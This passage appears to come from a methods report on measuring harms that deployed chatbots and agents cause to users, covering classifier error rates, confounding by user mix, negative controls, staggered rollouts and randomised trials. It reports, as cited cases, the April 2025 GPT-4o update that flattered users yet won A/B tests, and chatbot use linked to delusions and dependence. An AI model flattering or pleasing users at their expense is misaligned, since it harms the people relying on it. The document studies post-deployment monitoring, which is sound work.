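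An operator could compare how common each cluster is among different groups of users. A cluster about recovering deleted files that was five times as common among screen-reader users would be worth investigating. But a million transcripts sorted into 1,000 clusters average 1,000 per cluster, so a harm with 150 cases might be grouped into a broader topic and missed. Clusters also tend to reflect subject matter, and a refund that the agent handled correctly can produce a very similar transcript to one that it wrongly refused, particularly if the customer accepted the refusal. Clio is therefore more useful for finding possible harms to investigate than for measuring a group's risk.

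### How classifier errors distort a comparison

Once an operator has defined a harm, it can have software label every conversation. The result depends on the software's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and its specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is:

apparent rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

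A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds accurate. The table shows its results for 100,000 users in each group, assuming a true rate of 0.15% among adults and 0.45% among teenagers. Portuguese speakers, in the last row, have the same true rate as adults, but the classifier's specificity for them is only 98%, perhaps because it misreads common idioms.

| | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Apparent rate |
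| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults, true rate 0.15% | 135 | 999 | 1.13% |
| Teenagers, true rate 0.45% | 405 | 996 | 1.40% |
| Portuguese speakers, true rate 0.15% | 135 | 1,997 | 2.13% |

The teenagers' true relative risk is 3, but it appears to be 1.24 because nearly 1,000 false alarms in each group outnumber the real cases. The Portuguese speakers' risk is no higher than the adults' but appears to be 1.9 times as high. An operator who acted on these figures would investigate the Portuguese speakers instead of the teenagers.

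Missed cases can almost completely hide a disparity. If the classifier has 99% specificity in Portuguese but detects only 45% of real cases, a true relative risk of 3 appears as 1.06.

OpenAI's published rates cannot come directly from a classifier with 99% specificity, which would wrongly flag about 1% of users. If the 0.15% for suicidal planning is the uncorrected share of users flagged, specificity must be at least 99.85%. Even at 99.9%, about two-thirds of the flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI gives no error rates but acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases.

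Heavy use increases both harms and false alarms per person. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, a group whose members send 100 messages a week can look about ten times as troubled as one whose members send 10. Counting flags per message avoids this, but a crisis then counts for less if the person also sends many messages about other things.

Operators may misclassify users as well as harms. ChatGPT gives users its teenage version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Suppose the true harm rates are 1.5% for teenagers and 0.5% for adults. If a fifth of the users labelled as teenagers are adults, and 2% of those labelled as adults are teenagers, the measured rates are 1.3% and 0.52%. The measured relative risk is then 2.5 instead of 3, even if the operator classifies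 every harm correctly.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* provides some outside evidence on missed cases among teenagers. Testers at the institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these accounts triggered the promised alert to the parent. OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts worked. 凤凰网 also reports Common Sense Media's answer that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert.

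The dispute affects what the test implies about the system's sensitivity. If alerts were active on 13 accounts, the absence of alerts would suggest that the system catches fewer than about one in five such accounts. If they were active on only six, the limit would be about two in five. These limits assume that the accounts are independent and typical, which test accounts may not be. They also concern parental alerts, which may use a stricter threshold than OpenAI's statistics do. But if detection depends on weeks of history, any count that relies on detection will make new users appear safer than long-standing ones.

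### Correcting the rates with human labels

If the operator knows the classifier's error rates in each group, it can reverse the formula:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the adults, this gives (0.01134 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 0.15%. This correction is reliable only if the specificity is known precisely. If it is really 99.1% and the operator assumes 99%, the corrected rate for the adults comes out at 0.04% instead of 0.15%. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 human-labelled non-cases from each group.

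Having people check the flags is much cheaper. Suppose reviewers read the conversations of 400 flagged adults and 400 flagged teenagers. They should confirm about 48 of the adults (12%) and 116 of the teenagers (29%). Multiplying each share by the group's apparent rate gives 0.135% for adults and 0.405% for teenagers, which restores the ratio of 3. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.2 to 4.1, so 800 labels are enough to show a clear difference in this example.

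This removes the false alarms but not the effect of missed cases. For the Portuguese speakers, whose cases the classifier catches only 45% of the time, the ratio would rise from 1.06 to 1.5, still half its true value. Finding missed cases by random sampling is slow, because only about one in 6,600 unflagged adults is a missed case. Reviewers can find them faster by concentrating on users who scored just below the classifier's threshold. If the 2,000 adults closest to the threshold, out of 100,000 unflagged, include 10 of the 15 missed cases, reviewers will find one for every 200 people they check. They should also check a small random sample of the rest and weight each result according to how likely they were to select it. Without that sample, they will learn nothing about cases that the classifier scored as completely safe.

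Human labels contain errors too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each response had a right answer and the clinicians made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been right about 82% to 87% of the time. Even reviewers who are right 95% of the time would reduce the ratio in the adult and teenage example from 3 to about 2.4, because they would mistake some of the many false alarms for real cases. Having several reviewers read each case helps if they don't all make the same mistake. At least some of the reviewers of Portuguese conversations should be fluent in Portuguese.

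The operator has to repeat this work whenever it changes the classifier. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. If its privacy rules allow it to keep conversations, an operator could run the old and new classifiers on the same week of data. Any difference in the results would then come from the classifiers, since the users and the AI are the same.

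### Combining weak metrics

Many harms to an agent's users leave traces in several records, but each trace is too weak to rely on alone. A labelled sample of tasks can show how much weight to give each one. Suppose reviewers find that 1% of tasks caused harm, and that the business metrics were as follows:

| Event after the task | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
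| Repeat contact | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Reversed action | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Low rating | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

The odds that a task caused harm are 1 to 99 before the metrics are considered. A repeat contact multiplies these odds by 8, which raises the probability of harm to about 7%. A reversed action as well multiplies the odds by a further 15 and raises the probability to 55%, and a low rating in addition to both raises it to 92%. Adding up these probabilities for all of a group's tasks gives an estimate of how many harms the group suffered.

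Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the events are independent among harmful tasks and among harmless ones, which they often won't be. For example, if people usually have to contact support to reverse an action, the repeat contact adds little information. Suppose 80% of reversals come with a repeat contact, whether or not the task was harmful. The two events together then multiply the odds by only 15, and the probability of harm is 13% instead of 55%. A statistical model fitted to the labelled tasks can account for this dependence.

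In OpenAI's A/B test, ratings, side-by-side preferences and daily return visits all agreed, but all three partly reflect whether people enjoy talking to the chatbot. The testers' unease was the evidence least tied to what pleased users, but it had little influence on the decision.

The weights may also differ between groups. If support is available only in English, harmed Portuguese speakers may make repeat contact 10% of the time instead of 40%, and weights learned from English speakers would underestimate the harm to them. So the labelled sample needs enough tasks from each group to check the weights. It also needs tasks with no warning signs, because if the events in the table are independent, about 40% of harmful tasks trigger none of them. A reviewer would then have to read about 230 tasks without warning signs, on average, to find a harmful one.

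## Separating a change in the AI from a change in its users

Suppose an update makes an agent slightly safer for everyone. The rate of harm falls from 0.10% to 0.09% among adults and from 1.0% to 0.9% among minors. Over the same period, minors grow from 5% to 20% of users.

| | Before | After | After, with the old mix of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors' share of users | 5% | 20% | 5% |
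| Adults' rate of harm | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Minors' rate of harm | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Overall rate of harm | 0.145% | 0.252% | 0.131% |

The overall rate rises by 74% even though both groups are harmed less often. This is confounding by user mix, an apparent change in harm caused by a change in who uses the system or what they use it for. The usual correction is standardisation, which weights each group's new rate by its old share of users. Here that gives 0.95 × 0.09% + 0.05 × 0.9%, or about 0.131%, which is 10% below the old overall rate.

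The uncorrected figure still matters because the number of harmed minors per million users rises from 500 to 1,800. The operator may need to protect minors better even though the update did not cause the increase.

A standardised rate can also depend on the mix of users the analyst chooses. Suppose the update instead halves the adults' rate to 0.05% and raises the minors' rate to 1.2%. With the old mix, the overall rate falls by 26%. With the new mix, it stays at 0.28%. The operator also needs the separate rates, because neither overall figure shows that minors' risk has risen by a fifth.

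Standardisation corrects only for differences that the operator records. Suppose a tenth of minors use the agent as a companion and suffer harm at a rate of 5.5%, while the rate for other minors is 0.5%. The average for all minors is 1.0%. If the companion users grow to a fifth of all minors, the average rises to 1.5%, although the agent hasn't changed. An operator who adjusts for age but not for type of use would wrongly attribute the rise to the latest update.

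But adjusting for type of use could be a mistake if the update made the agent more appealing as a companion. The growth in companion use would then be part of the harm, and the adjustment would remove it from the estimate. An update can also drive away the people it harms, so that the remaining users show less harm than it caused. An operator can avoid both problems by grouping users by how they used the agent before the release, then following everyone in each group, including those who leave.

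### Changed inputs and changed performance in clinical AI

Researchers who monitor clinical prediction models face the same problem. A model's accuracy may fall because a hospital starts to admit different patients, or because the same kinds of patients now have different outcomes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes by changing one at a time. In the opening example, the new mix at the old rates would produce an overall rate of 0.280%. The change in mix adds 0.135 percentage points and the lower rates subtract 0.028, for a total rise of 0.107.

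Their method, SHIFT, applies this split within subgroups. The analyst chooses the smallest subgroup worth considering and the largest acceptable drop in performance. SHIFT then tests whether any subgroup of at least that size has a larger drop because of changed inputs, and runs a separate test for larger drops caused by changed outcomes. If either test finds such a subgroup, a second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the drop, such as a change in how doctors record a disease.

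The second stage flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation. Small datasets rule out little, so they may leave a long list of flagged variables. SHIFT also compares the same model in two settings. If the agent was updated between them, the part of the change that the mix doesn't explain would include the effects of the update and of anything else that changed, such as a redesigned booking website.

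In their position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose first testing for changes in the patients' data and in the relationship between those data and the correct answer. If either has changed, a separate test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. The last step, which they call an open problem, is to find the affected subgroups. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

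One of the proposed tests compares the joint distribution of patients' features and the model's correctness before and after release. It can detect a decline in one group even when overall accuracy is stable, but it can also raise an alarm when only the mix of patients has changed. In the opening example, it could flag the agent because more minors use it, even though the agent became safer for them. After an alarm, an operator would have to compare results within each age group.

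These tests also need correct answers for cases that arise after release, and Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that these are often late, expensive or unavailable. They suggest having experts label the most informative cases, or using a substitute such as billing codes. They exclude language models because, they argue, monitoring is unsolved even for simpler predictive systems. Agents add another difficulty, because a task can have many acceptable results.

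### Comparing people with themselves

People who take a drug differ from people who don't, partly because they are ill. A self-controlled case series therefore compares people with themselves. It includes only people who had the harmful event, and compares how often it happened while they were taking the drug and while they weren't. Traits that stay constant, such as genes or a long-standing illness, cancel out.

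Suppose 100 people each had one mental health crisis during a ten-month period, and each used a companion agent for two of those months. If 30 of the crises happened during the months of use, there were 15 crises per month of use and 8.75 (70 ÷ 8) per month without use. The relative risk is about 1.7, and fixed differences between users and non-users cannot explain it.

Distress changes over time, though. If someone downloads the agent after a breakup and has a crisis the same month, the crisis will count as evidence of harm from the agent under this design, even if the breakup caused both the download and the crisis. An analyst could check whether crises were already becoming more common in the weeks before people first used the agent, which would suggest that the distress came first.

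Antibiotics pose a similar problem because the infection being treated may cause the harm. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* applies the self-controlled design to fluoroquinolones, other common antibiotics, and illness with fever. If the risk rises by a similar amount after all three, the infection is a more likely cause than the particular drug. The equivalent for a companion agent would be to study people who went through a breakup or bereavement without starting to use the agent.

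Existing studies of chatbots can't establish which came first. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, and 57% of the reports described social isolation. The isolation could have led to the chatbot use or resulted from it, as in OpenAI's study of heavy users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI about companionship and well-being, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. The researchers adjusted for differences between people who shared their chats and people who didn't, but that adjustment doesn't account for why people started using the chatbot.

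A self-controlled comparison also assumes that the harm doesn't affect later use. But a person whose agent empties their bank account will probably stop using it, which shortens the period of exposure and makes the agent look more dangerous than it is.

The effects of an update are also hard to isolate if every user receives it on the same day. All the exposed time then comes after all the unexposed time, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of the update from those of a news story or the start of the school holidays at about the same time. This is less of a problem with drugs because patients start them on different dates, so some are taking the drug while others aren't.

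An interrupted time series helps a little in separating a change in the AI from a change in its users. The analyst fits a trend to the period before the release, then estimates whether the outcome jumped at the release and whether its slope changed afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this design on a forum for people with AI partners, tracking the daily mood and topics of posts around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The design accounts for an existing steady trend, but not for a sudden arrival of new posters on release day. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links each review of the Character.AI app to the version available when the user posted it. This comparison has a similar weakness, because an unpopular update may prompt reviews from people who would not otherwise have written one.

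The timing of the harms reported in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* has several possible explanations. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. The researchers note that the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats both arrived in April, but that growing use could also explain the pattern. The survey's timing is another possible explanation, because it ran from August 2025 to February 2026 and people may be more likely to report recent harms.

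### Comparing similar products

Drug researchers also compare patients who take different drugs for the same illness. For example, a study of bleeding might compare people who take dabigatran for an irregular heartbeat with people who take warfarin for it. Both groups have the illness, so the illness is less likely to explain a difference in bleeding. An analyst could similarly compare new users of two companion agents, assuming that both groups were looking for company.

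That assumption fails if people in more distress prefer one of the agents, perhaps because it remembers past conversations. Suppose 20% of the first agent's new users and 10% of the second's are already in severe distress. If, with either agent, 5% of severely distressed people and 0.5% of others have a crisis, the crisis rates are 1.4% and 0.95%. The first agent appears to raise the risk by almost half, although neither agent has any effect.

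Like a ratio of reports, the comparison can also miss a fault that both agents share. A company seldom has access to a competitor's usage logs, but one with several agents of its own could compare those if they serve similar people.

### How often standard methods find harm that isn't there

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested how well such designs protect against bias. They reproduced three published drug analyses on US health data, then applied the same designs to negative controls, here drugs that should not cause the harm being studied. A drug qualified only if its label didn't mention the harm or anything related to it, a standard reference book didn't list the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study showing that the drug caused the harm.

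The shares of these drugs that showed a statistically significant effect were far higher than the 5% or so expected if chance were the only source of error.

| Design | What it compares | Significant effects among negative controls | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort | Users of the drug and patients with the same illness on other drugs | 17 of 34 (50%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| Case-control | Past drug use of people with and without the harm | 33 of 46 (72%) | 5 of 46 (11%) |
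| Self-controlled case series | The same people at different times | 33 of 46 (72%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |

For the calibration, each control gives an estimated relative risk that should be 1, and the analyst takes its logarithm, which should be 0. The analyst then fits a normal distribution to the bias in these logarithms, allowing for the chance error in each. If this distribution has mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a new drug has a log estimate *y* with standard error *s*, the calibrated test statistic is:

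z = (*y* − μ) ÷ √(τ² + *s*²)

An ordinary test sets both μ and τ to zero. In the case-control analysis, μ was 0.90, which means that a harmless drug typically appeared to multiply the odds of stomach bleeding by about 2.5. The antidepressant sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2, slightly below what was typical for a harmless drug. Its ordinary p-value was below 0.001, but its calibrated p-value was 0.71, so the result was not strong evidence that sertraline causes bleeding.

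The cohort design had almost no bias on average, but half of its negative controls were still statistically significant. Some estimates were too high and others too low, with a τ of 0.54, so a typical bias multiplied or divided the result by about 1.7. Isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, had an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, and the association remained statistically significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

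These error rates come from two databases, and Schuemie and colleagues warn against applying them to others. Some of the controls may also have been unsuitable for the design, but removing six drugs that doctors give for ulcers or anaemia, conditions associated with stomach bleeding, reduced the average bias only from 0.90 to 0.76. A more serious problem, as in the vaccine study, is that calibration will probably cause researchers to miss many real harms.

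For an agent with millions of users, τ is the most important part of the formula, because more data shrink *s* but leave the bias unchanged. Suppose an operator estimates that an update raised a group's risk by 20%, with a standard error of 0.02 on the log scale. The ordinary z is about 9. If negative controls give a μ of 0.10 and a τ of 0.15, the calibrated z is about 0.5, which is too small to be evidence of harm.

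### Choosing negative controls for an agent

Besides complaints about things an agent can't affect, such as the weather, an operator could use as controls releases that should have had no effect on harm, such as a new icon. It would measure the apparent change in minors' rate of harm around 30 or 40 of these releases, then compare the spread of those changes with the change around a release that altered the agent's behaviour. The harm would stay the same and only the release would vary, much as Schuemie and colleagues studied one harm across different drugs.

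A release that only changes the icon attracts no press coverage and few new users, so using such releases as negative controls would greatly underestimate the bias when a major release brings in thousands of teenagers. Schuemie and colleagues make a similar point about research on diet, where other foods are probably good negative controls but the last digit of a person's zip code is not, because studying it would reveal no bias. The best controls for a major release may be heavily advertised releases that changed only the agent's appearance, but an operator may have very few of those.

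Some methods go further and use negative controls to remove the bias caused by an unmeasured trait such as distress. *Negative controls and how to use them* describes one that combines a harm the product can't cause with an exposure that can't cause the harm under study. It requires that only the unmeasured trait connects the two, which is hard to meet for a companion agent because people who spend a lot of time online may differ from others in many ways besides distress.

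### Evidence from a staggered introduction

When a company introduces a system to different people at different times, the people still waiting for it show roughly what would have happened without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used this kind of natural experiment to study an AI assistant for customer-support staff. The assistant, based on GPT-3, read customers' chats and suggested replies that staff could use, edit or ignore. It was not an AI agent, because it did not act on its own, but the researchers measured outcomes with the kind of business metrics an agent's operator would have.

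The study covered 5,172 workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small US businesses. Most of those who received the assistant got it in late 2020 or early 2021. Colleagues in the same team started at different times because only two people ran the training sessions and managers tried not to send a whole team at once. The company assigned customers to whoever was available, so a change in the mix of customers is unlikely to explain differences between workers.

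Workers who later received the assistant resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never received it. After receiving it they resolved 2.5, so simply comparing workers with and without the assistant would make the improvement appear to be 47%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in workers who have just received the assistant with the change over the same months in those who haven't. The estimated gain was 24% when they controlled only for month and location, and 15% when they also controlled for each worker's usual performance and length of service. Other versions of the method gave gains of between 0.22 and 0.58 problems an hour, compared with 0.30 in the main analysis, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

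| Workers | Problems resolved per hour | Quality of service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | Up 0.30 (15%) | No significant change |
| Least skilled fifth | Up 0.5 (36%) | Improved |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Small, significant fall |
| Less than a month in the job | Up 0.7 | Improved |
| More than a year in the job | No effect | Small, significant fall |

Quality here means the share of problems resolved and customers' satisfaction. On average, the share resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and satisfaction barely changed. Customers of the best staff got slightly worse service, but a manager who looked only at these averages would have missed the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions may have distracted skilled workers or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

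Part of this fall could be regression to the mean. The researchers ranked workers by their results over the three months before they received the assistant, and people who have just had an unusually good spell tend to do worse afterwards. The researchers found no sign of this in the number of problems resolved per hour, but they didn't check the quality measures that fell. Regression to the mean is less of a concern in the results by length of service, because a good spell doesn't change how long someone has been in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI assistance can disrupt the work of top performers.

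Technical failures provided a second natural experiment. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it still finished chats faster than they had before receiving it, and the gain seemed larger after several months of use. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, but they suggest a problem for self-controlled designs, which often treat time away from a product as unexposed. If an agent changes people's habits, its benefits and harms may continue after they stop using it.

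An operator could release an agent's update in stages and make the same comparison within each group. Suppose harm among minors rises from 1.0% to 1.3% where the update is live and from 1.0% to 1.2% where it isn't. The update's estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points, because harm rose 0.3 points with it and 0.2 points without it. But with 10,000 minors on each side, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so the result could easily be due to chance.

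The comparison also depends on both groups following similar trends if there were no update. Companies often release new versions first to paying customers, keen volunteers or English speakers, whose use may already be changing faster. If all Portuguese speakers receive the update last, on the same day, there are no Portuguese speakers without it to compare them with. Choosing at random who gets the update first is a stronger remedy.

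### When people act on the predictions

Monitoring becomes harder when the AI's output changes what happens next. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors use the prediction to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. For each patient, the hospital learns what happened either with an appointment or without one, but never both.

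Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 patients will stay out of hospital without an appointment. Half have a 5% risk of returning and half a 25% risk, so the prediction is right for 85% of the 1,000. Doctors notice the difference in risk and give appointments to 400 of the riskier patients. Of the 600 who go without, about 50 return, and the model appears to be right 92% of the time.

If the riskier patients' risk then rises to 45%, the model's true accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, but its accuracy among the patients without appointments falls only from 92% to 88%. A monitor that uses those patients' results would be slow to detect the drop, and the patients whose risk has increased are the ones missing from its data.

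The analyst can correct this by giving more weight to untreated patients of the kinds who are usually treated. Only one in five of the riskier patients went without an appointment, so each of those untreated patients counts five times, and the estimate returns to 85%. This works only if the analyst knows the factors behind doctors' decisions and if some patients of every kind go untreated. The more closely doctors follow an accurate model, the less likely the second condition is to hold.

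Feng and colleagues compared a monitor that ignored this problem with six that allowed for it. The six paired each of three standards of performance with each of two sources of data, one where doctors chose the treatment and one where chance partly decided it. They simulated a sudden rise in patients' risk, either for everyone or for a subgroup of 35% or 40% of patients.

The monitor without a correction was the fastest when the change affected everybody, but only because doctors' actions had already made the model look worse before the change. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the corrected monitors, the most sensitive checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any of several groups of patients. Partly randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received the treatment doctors chose less often. These results come from simulated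 patients, and every simulation contained a real decline, so they don't show how often the monitors would raise false alarms in a hospital.

Agents could create the same distortion. Suppose an operator's software passes some risky tasks to human staff and leaves the rest to the agent. Of 10,000 tasks from Portuguese speakers, 1,000 carry a 10% risk of harm and the others carry 0.5%. If the agent did all of them, it would cause harm in 1.45% of tasks. If staff take 900 of the risky ones, the rate among the agent's remaining tasks is about 0.6%. An update that doubles the agent's risk on risky tasks would then raise its rate only to about 0.7%, whereas the rate would rise from 1.45% to 2.45% if the agent did every task.

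The lower rate correctly describes what users experience while staff are available, but it would poorly predict what would happen if the operator cut staff or raised the threshold for passing tasks to them. To track the agent's own performance, the operator could let it draft an action for some of the risky tasks and have staff judge the draft before anything happens. That would reveal the doubled risk without exposing those users to it.

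## Randomised releases and experiments with agents acting for people

An operator can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who gets an update. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the new version or the old one, and the operator compares the two groups, called arms, over the same period. If the share of users who are minors rises from 5% to 20% during the test, it rises by about the same amount in both arms, so the change can't explain a difference in harm between them. The same is true of traits the operator never records, such as distress.

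The operator still has to count people who leave, and it should compare everyone by the version it assigned them, even if they later switch back.

Companies often release an update gradually, to 1% of users at first and then to more. A gradual release keeps the benefits of randomisation only if the operator compares people within the same period. Suppose an agent has 100,000 users, and an update that has no effect on harm reaches 1% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. School holidays in the second week double everyone's rate of harm from 0.5% to 1.0%. The two versions have equal rates within each week, but over the two weeks combined the rate is 0.99% on the new version and 0.67% on the old one, because nearly all use of the new version took place in the second week.

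A long-term holdback keeps a small random group on an old version, or without a feature, for months. It can reveal harms that build up slowly, such as dependence or loss of skill, and harms that several releases share, such as the flattery in successive versions of GPT-4o. But the old version may stop working with websites that have changed, and the holdback group still needs security fixes, so over time the groups differ in more than the feature under study.

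Randomisation doesn't fix a bad metric. The A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update wasn't confounded by user mix, but the version that flattered people still scored better. Randomisation also doesn't help if the update itself changes who reports harm, for instance by moving the complaint button.

### The cost of small groups

Chance balances the arms within a subgroup as well as overall, but the subgroup has to be large enough to show a difference. If a harm's rate is *p*₁ on the old version and *p*₂ on the new one, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

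n = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and *z*₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.0% then requires about 4,700 people in each arm. If the operator tests 200 groups and applies the Bonferroni correction, *z*₁ rises to 3.66 and each arm needs about 12,000 people from the group.

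The next table applies this to a group that makes up 1% of users. In the last row, the operator looks only at the overall rate, which rises from 0.5% to 0.505%.

| Test | Group members per arm | Users per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This group only, chosen in advance | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| This group as one of 200 | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| All users together | 314,000 | 31 million |

Searching 200 groups is therefore expensive, but it still takes far fewer users than waiting for the harm to appear in the average.

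A small first release needs even more users in total. If only 5% of users get the new version, about 3,200 of them must belong to the group, so the agent needs about 6.4 million users, before any correction for multiple tests. All these figures assume that the operator's logs record every harm. If the operator relies on complaints instead, and one harmed user in twenty complains, the single planned test needs about 94,000 group members per arm rather than 4,700.

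### Stopping a trial that harms an unnamed group

A trial exposes people to the new version until somebody stops it. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, show that the usual stopping rules protect small groups poorly because they use results pooled across all participants. In one simulated trial, half of 2,000 participants received a treatment that had no effect on most people but raised a measure of harm by up to one standard deviation in a tenth of them. A common stopping rule, applied once at the halfway point, stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was largest.

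This is because pooling dilutes the effect on the harmed tenth of users. At the halfway point, the pooled test statistic should average about 1.6, below the threshold of 2.37, while a test of only the harmed tenth would average 5. In general, pooling multiplies the expected statistic by the square root of the group's share, here √0.1.

If nobody knows which group is harmed, an investigator can try to estimate it during the trial. Adam and colleagues' method, CLASH, works in two stages. First, a machine-learning model uses recorded traits to estimate the treatment's effect on each participant. The estimate for a participant comes from a model trained without that person's own result, because otherwise people with bad results by chance would look harmed. CLASH then converts each estimate τ, with standard error σ, into a weight:

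w = 1 − Φ[(δ − τ) ÷ σ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is a small effect, set below the smallest harm the investigator wants to detect. With δ at 0.1, someone with an estimated effect of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.98. Someone with an estimated effect of zero and the same standard error gets 0.31, but only 0.02 if the standard error is 0.05. As data accumulate, the weights approach 1 for harmed people and 0 for the rest.

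In the second stage, the investigator runs an ordinary stopping test with these weights, so the result depends mostly on the people who appear to be harmed.

Adam and colleagues tried CLASH on data from a technology company's A/B test of a software update, with 500,000 participants in eight regions. The update clearly worsened the experience in one region, slightly worsened it in three, made no significant difference in two and improved it in two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH would have stopped the A/B test after 40,000, and the pooled test would have stopped it after 60,000. A test using only data from the worst region would also have stopped it after 40,000.

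That gain is useful, but the case was fairly easy because the pooled test also found the harm. In the main simulations, the harmed group made up at least an eighth of participants, far more than the 1% in the power example. CLASH also performed poorly with 200 participants or 500 recorded traits, and its guarantee against unnecessary stopping holds only for large samples. CLASH can't protect blind users if the operator doesn't record any trait related to screen-reader use.

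When a fault has immediate effects, an operator can stop much sooner. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new versions of its apps on a random group of users while another random group keeps the existing version. The test is anytime-valid, so engineers can check the results continuously. It compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the time a film takes to start, because a longer delay matters most to people with slow connections, who may already be close to giving up.

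In one release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect longer delays. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented some devices from playing anything. The company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Lindon and colleagues present these two successes as case studies but don't report how many faults the test has missed.

Harms to small groups are still hard to detect when a test compares whole distributions. If an update slows the app for only 1% of users, the share of delays above any given length can rise by at most one percentage point. By the paper's formula, detecting a one-point rise with a 1% false-alarm rate would take about 370,000 observations in each arm. Tests also take longer on rarely used devices because the data arrive slowly, and the same would probably be true of assistive software. An agent's faults can also take longer to appear than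 a film's failure to play. For example, a traveller may not discover a wrong booking for weeks.

### Trials that contradict the short-term metric

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial whose outcome depended on when the researchers measured it. They gave nearly 1,000 maths students one of two AI tutors based on GPT-4, or no AI tutor. GPT Base resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

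| Compared with students who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice problems, with the AI | 48% better | 127% better |
| Exam, without the AI | 17% worse | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". An operator who judged it by practice scores would have seen a large benefit, and adding more users would only have made that estimate more precise. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, reports no exam gain from it despite a very large gain in practice. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether weaker students lost more than stronger ones.

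A metric can also worsen when some users benefit. Nie, Chandak and colleagues found in *The GPT Surprise* that offering students in a large online coding class a chat with a language model reduced their engagement but raised exam performance among those who adopted it.

Randomising who is offered a feature removes confounding, but comparing adopters with everyone else brings it back, because adopters choose to use the feature. An operator can instead compare everyone offered the feature with everyone not offered it. Suppose 20% of the people offered a companion feature use it, and the rate of harm is 0.6% among everyone offered it and 0.5% among everyone else. If the offer affects only the people who accept it, the feature raises adopters' rate of harm by 0.5 percentage points (the 0.1-point difference divided by 0.2).

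OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the four-week chatbot trial mentioned earlier, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned the 981 participants to nine conditions. These combined three ways to use ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

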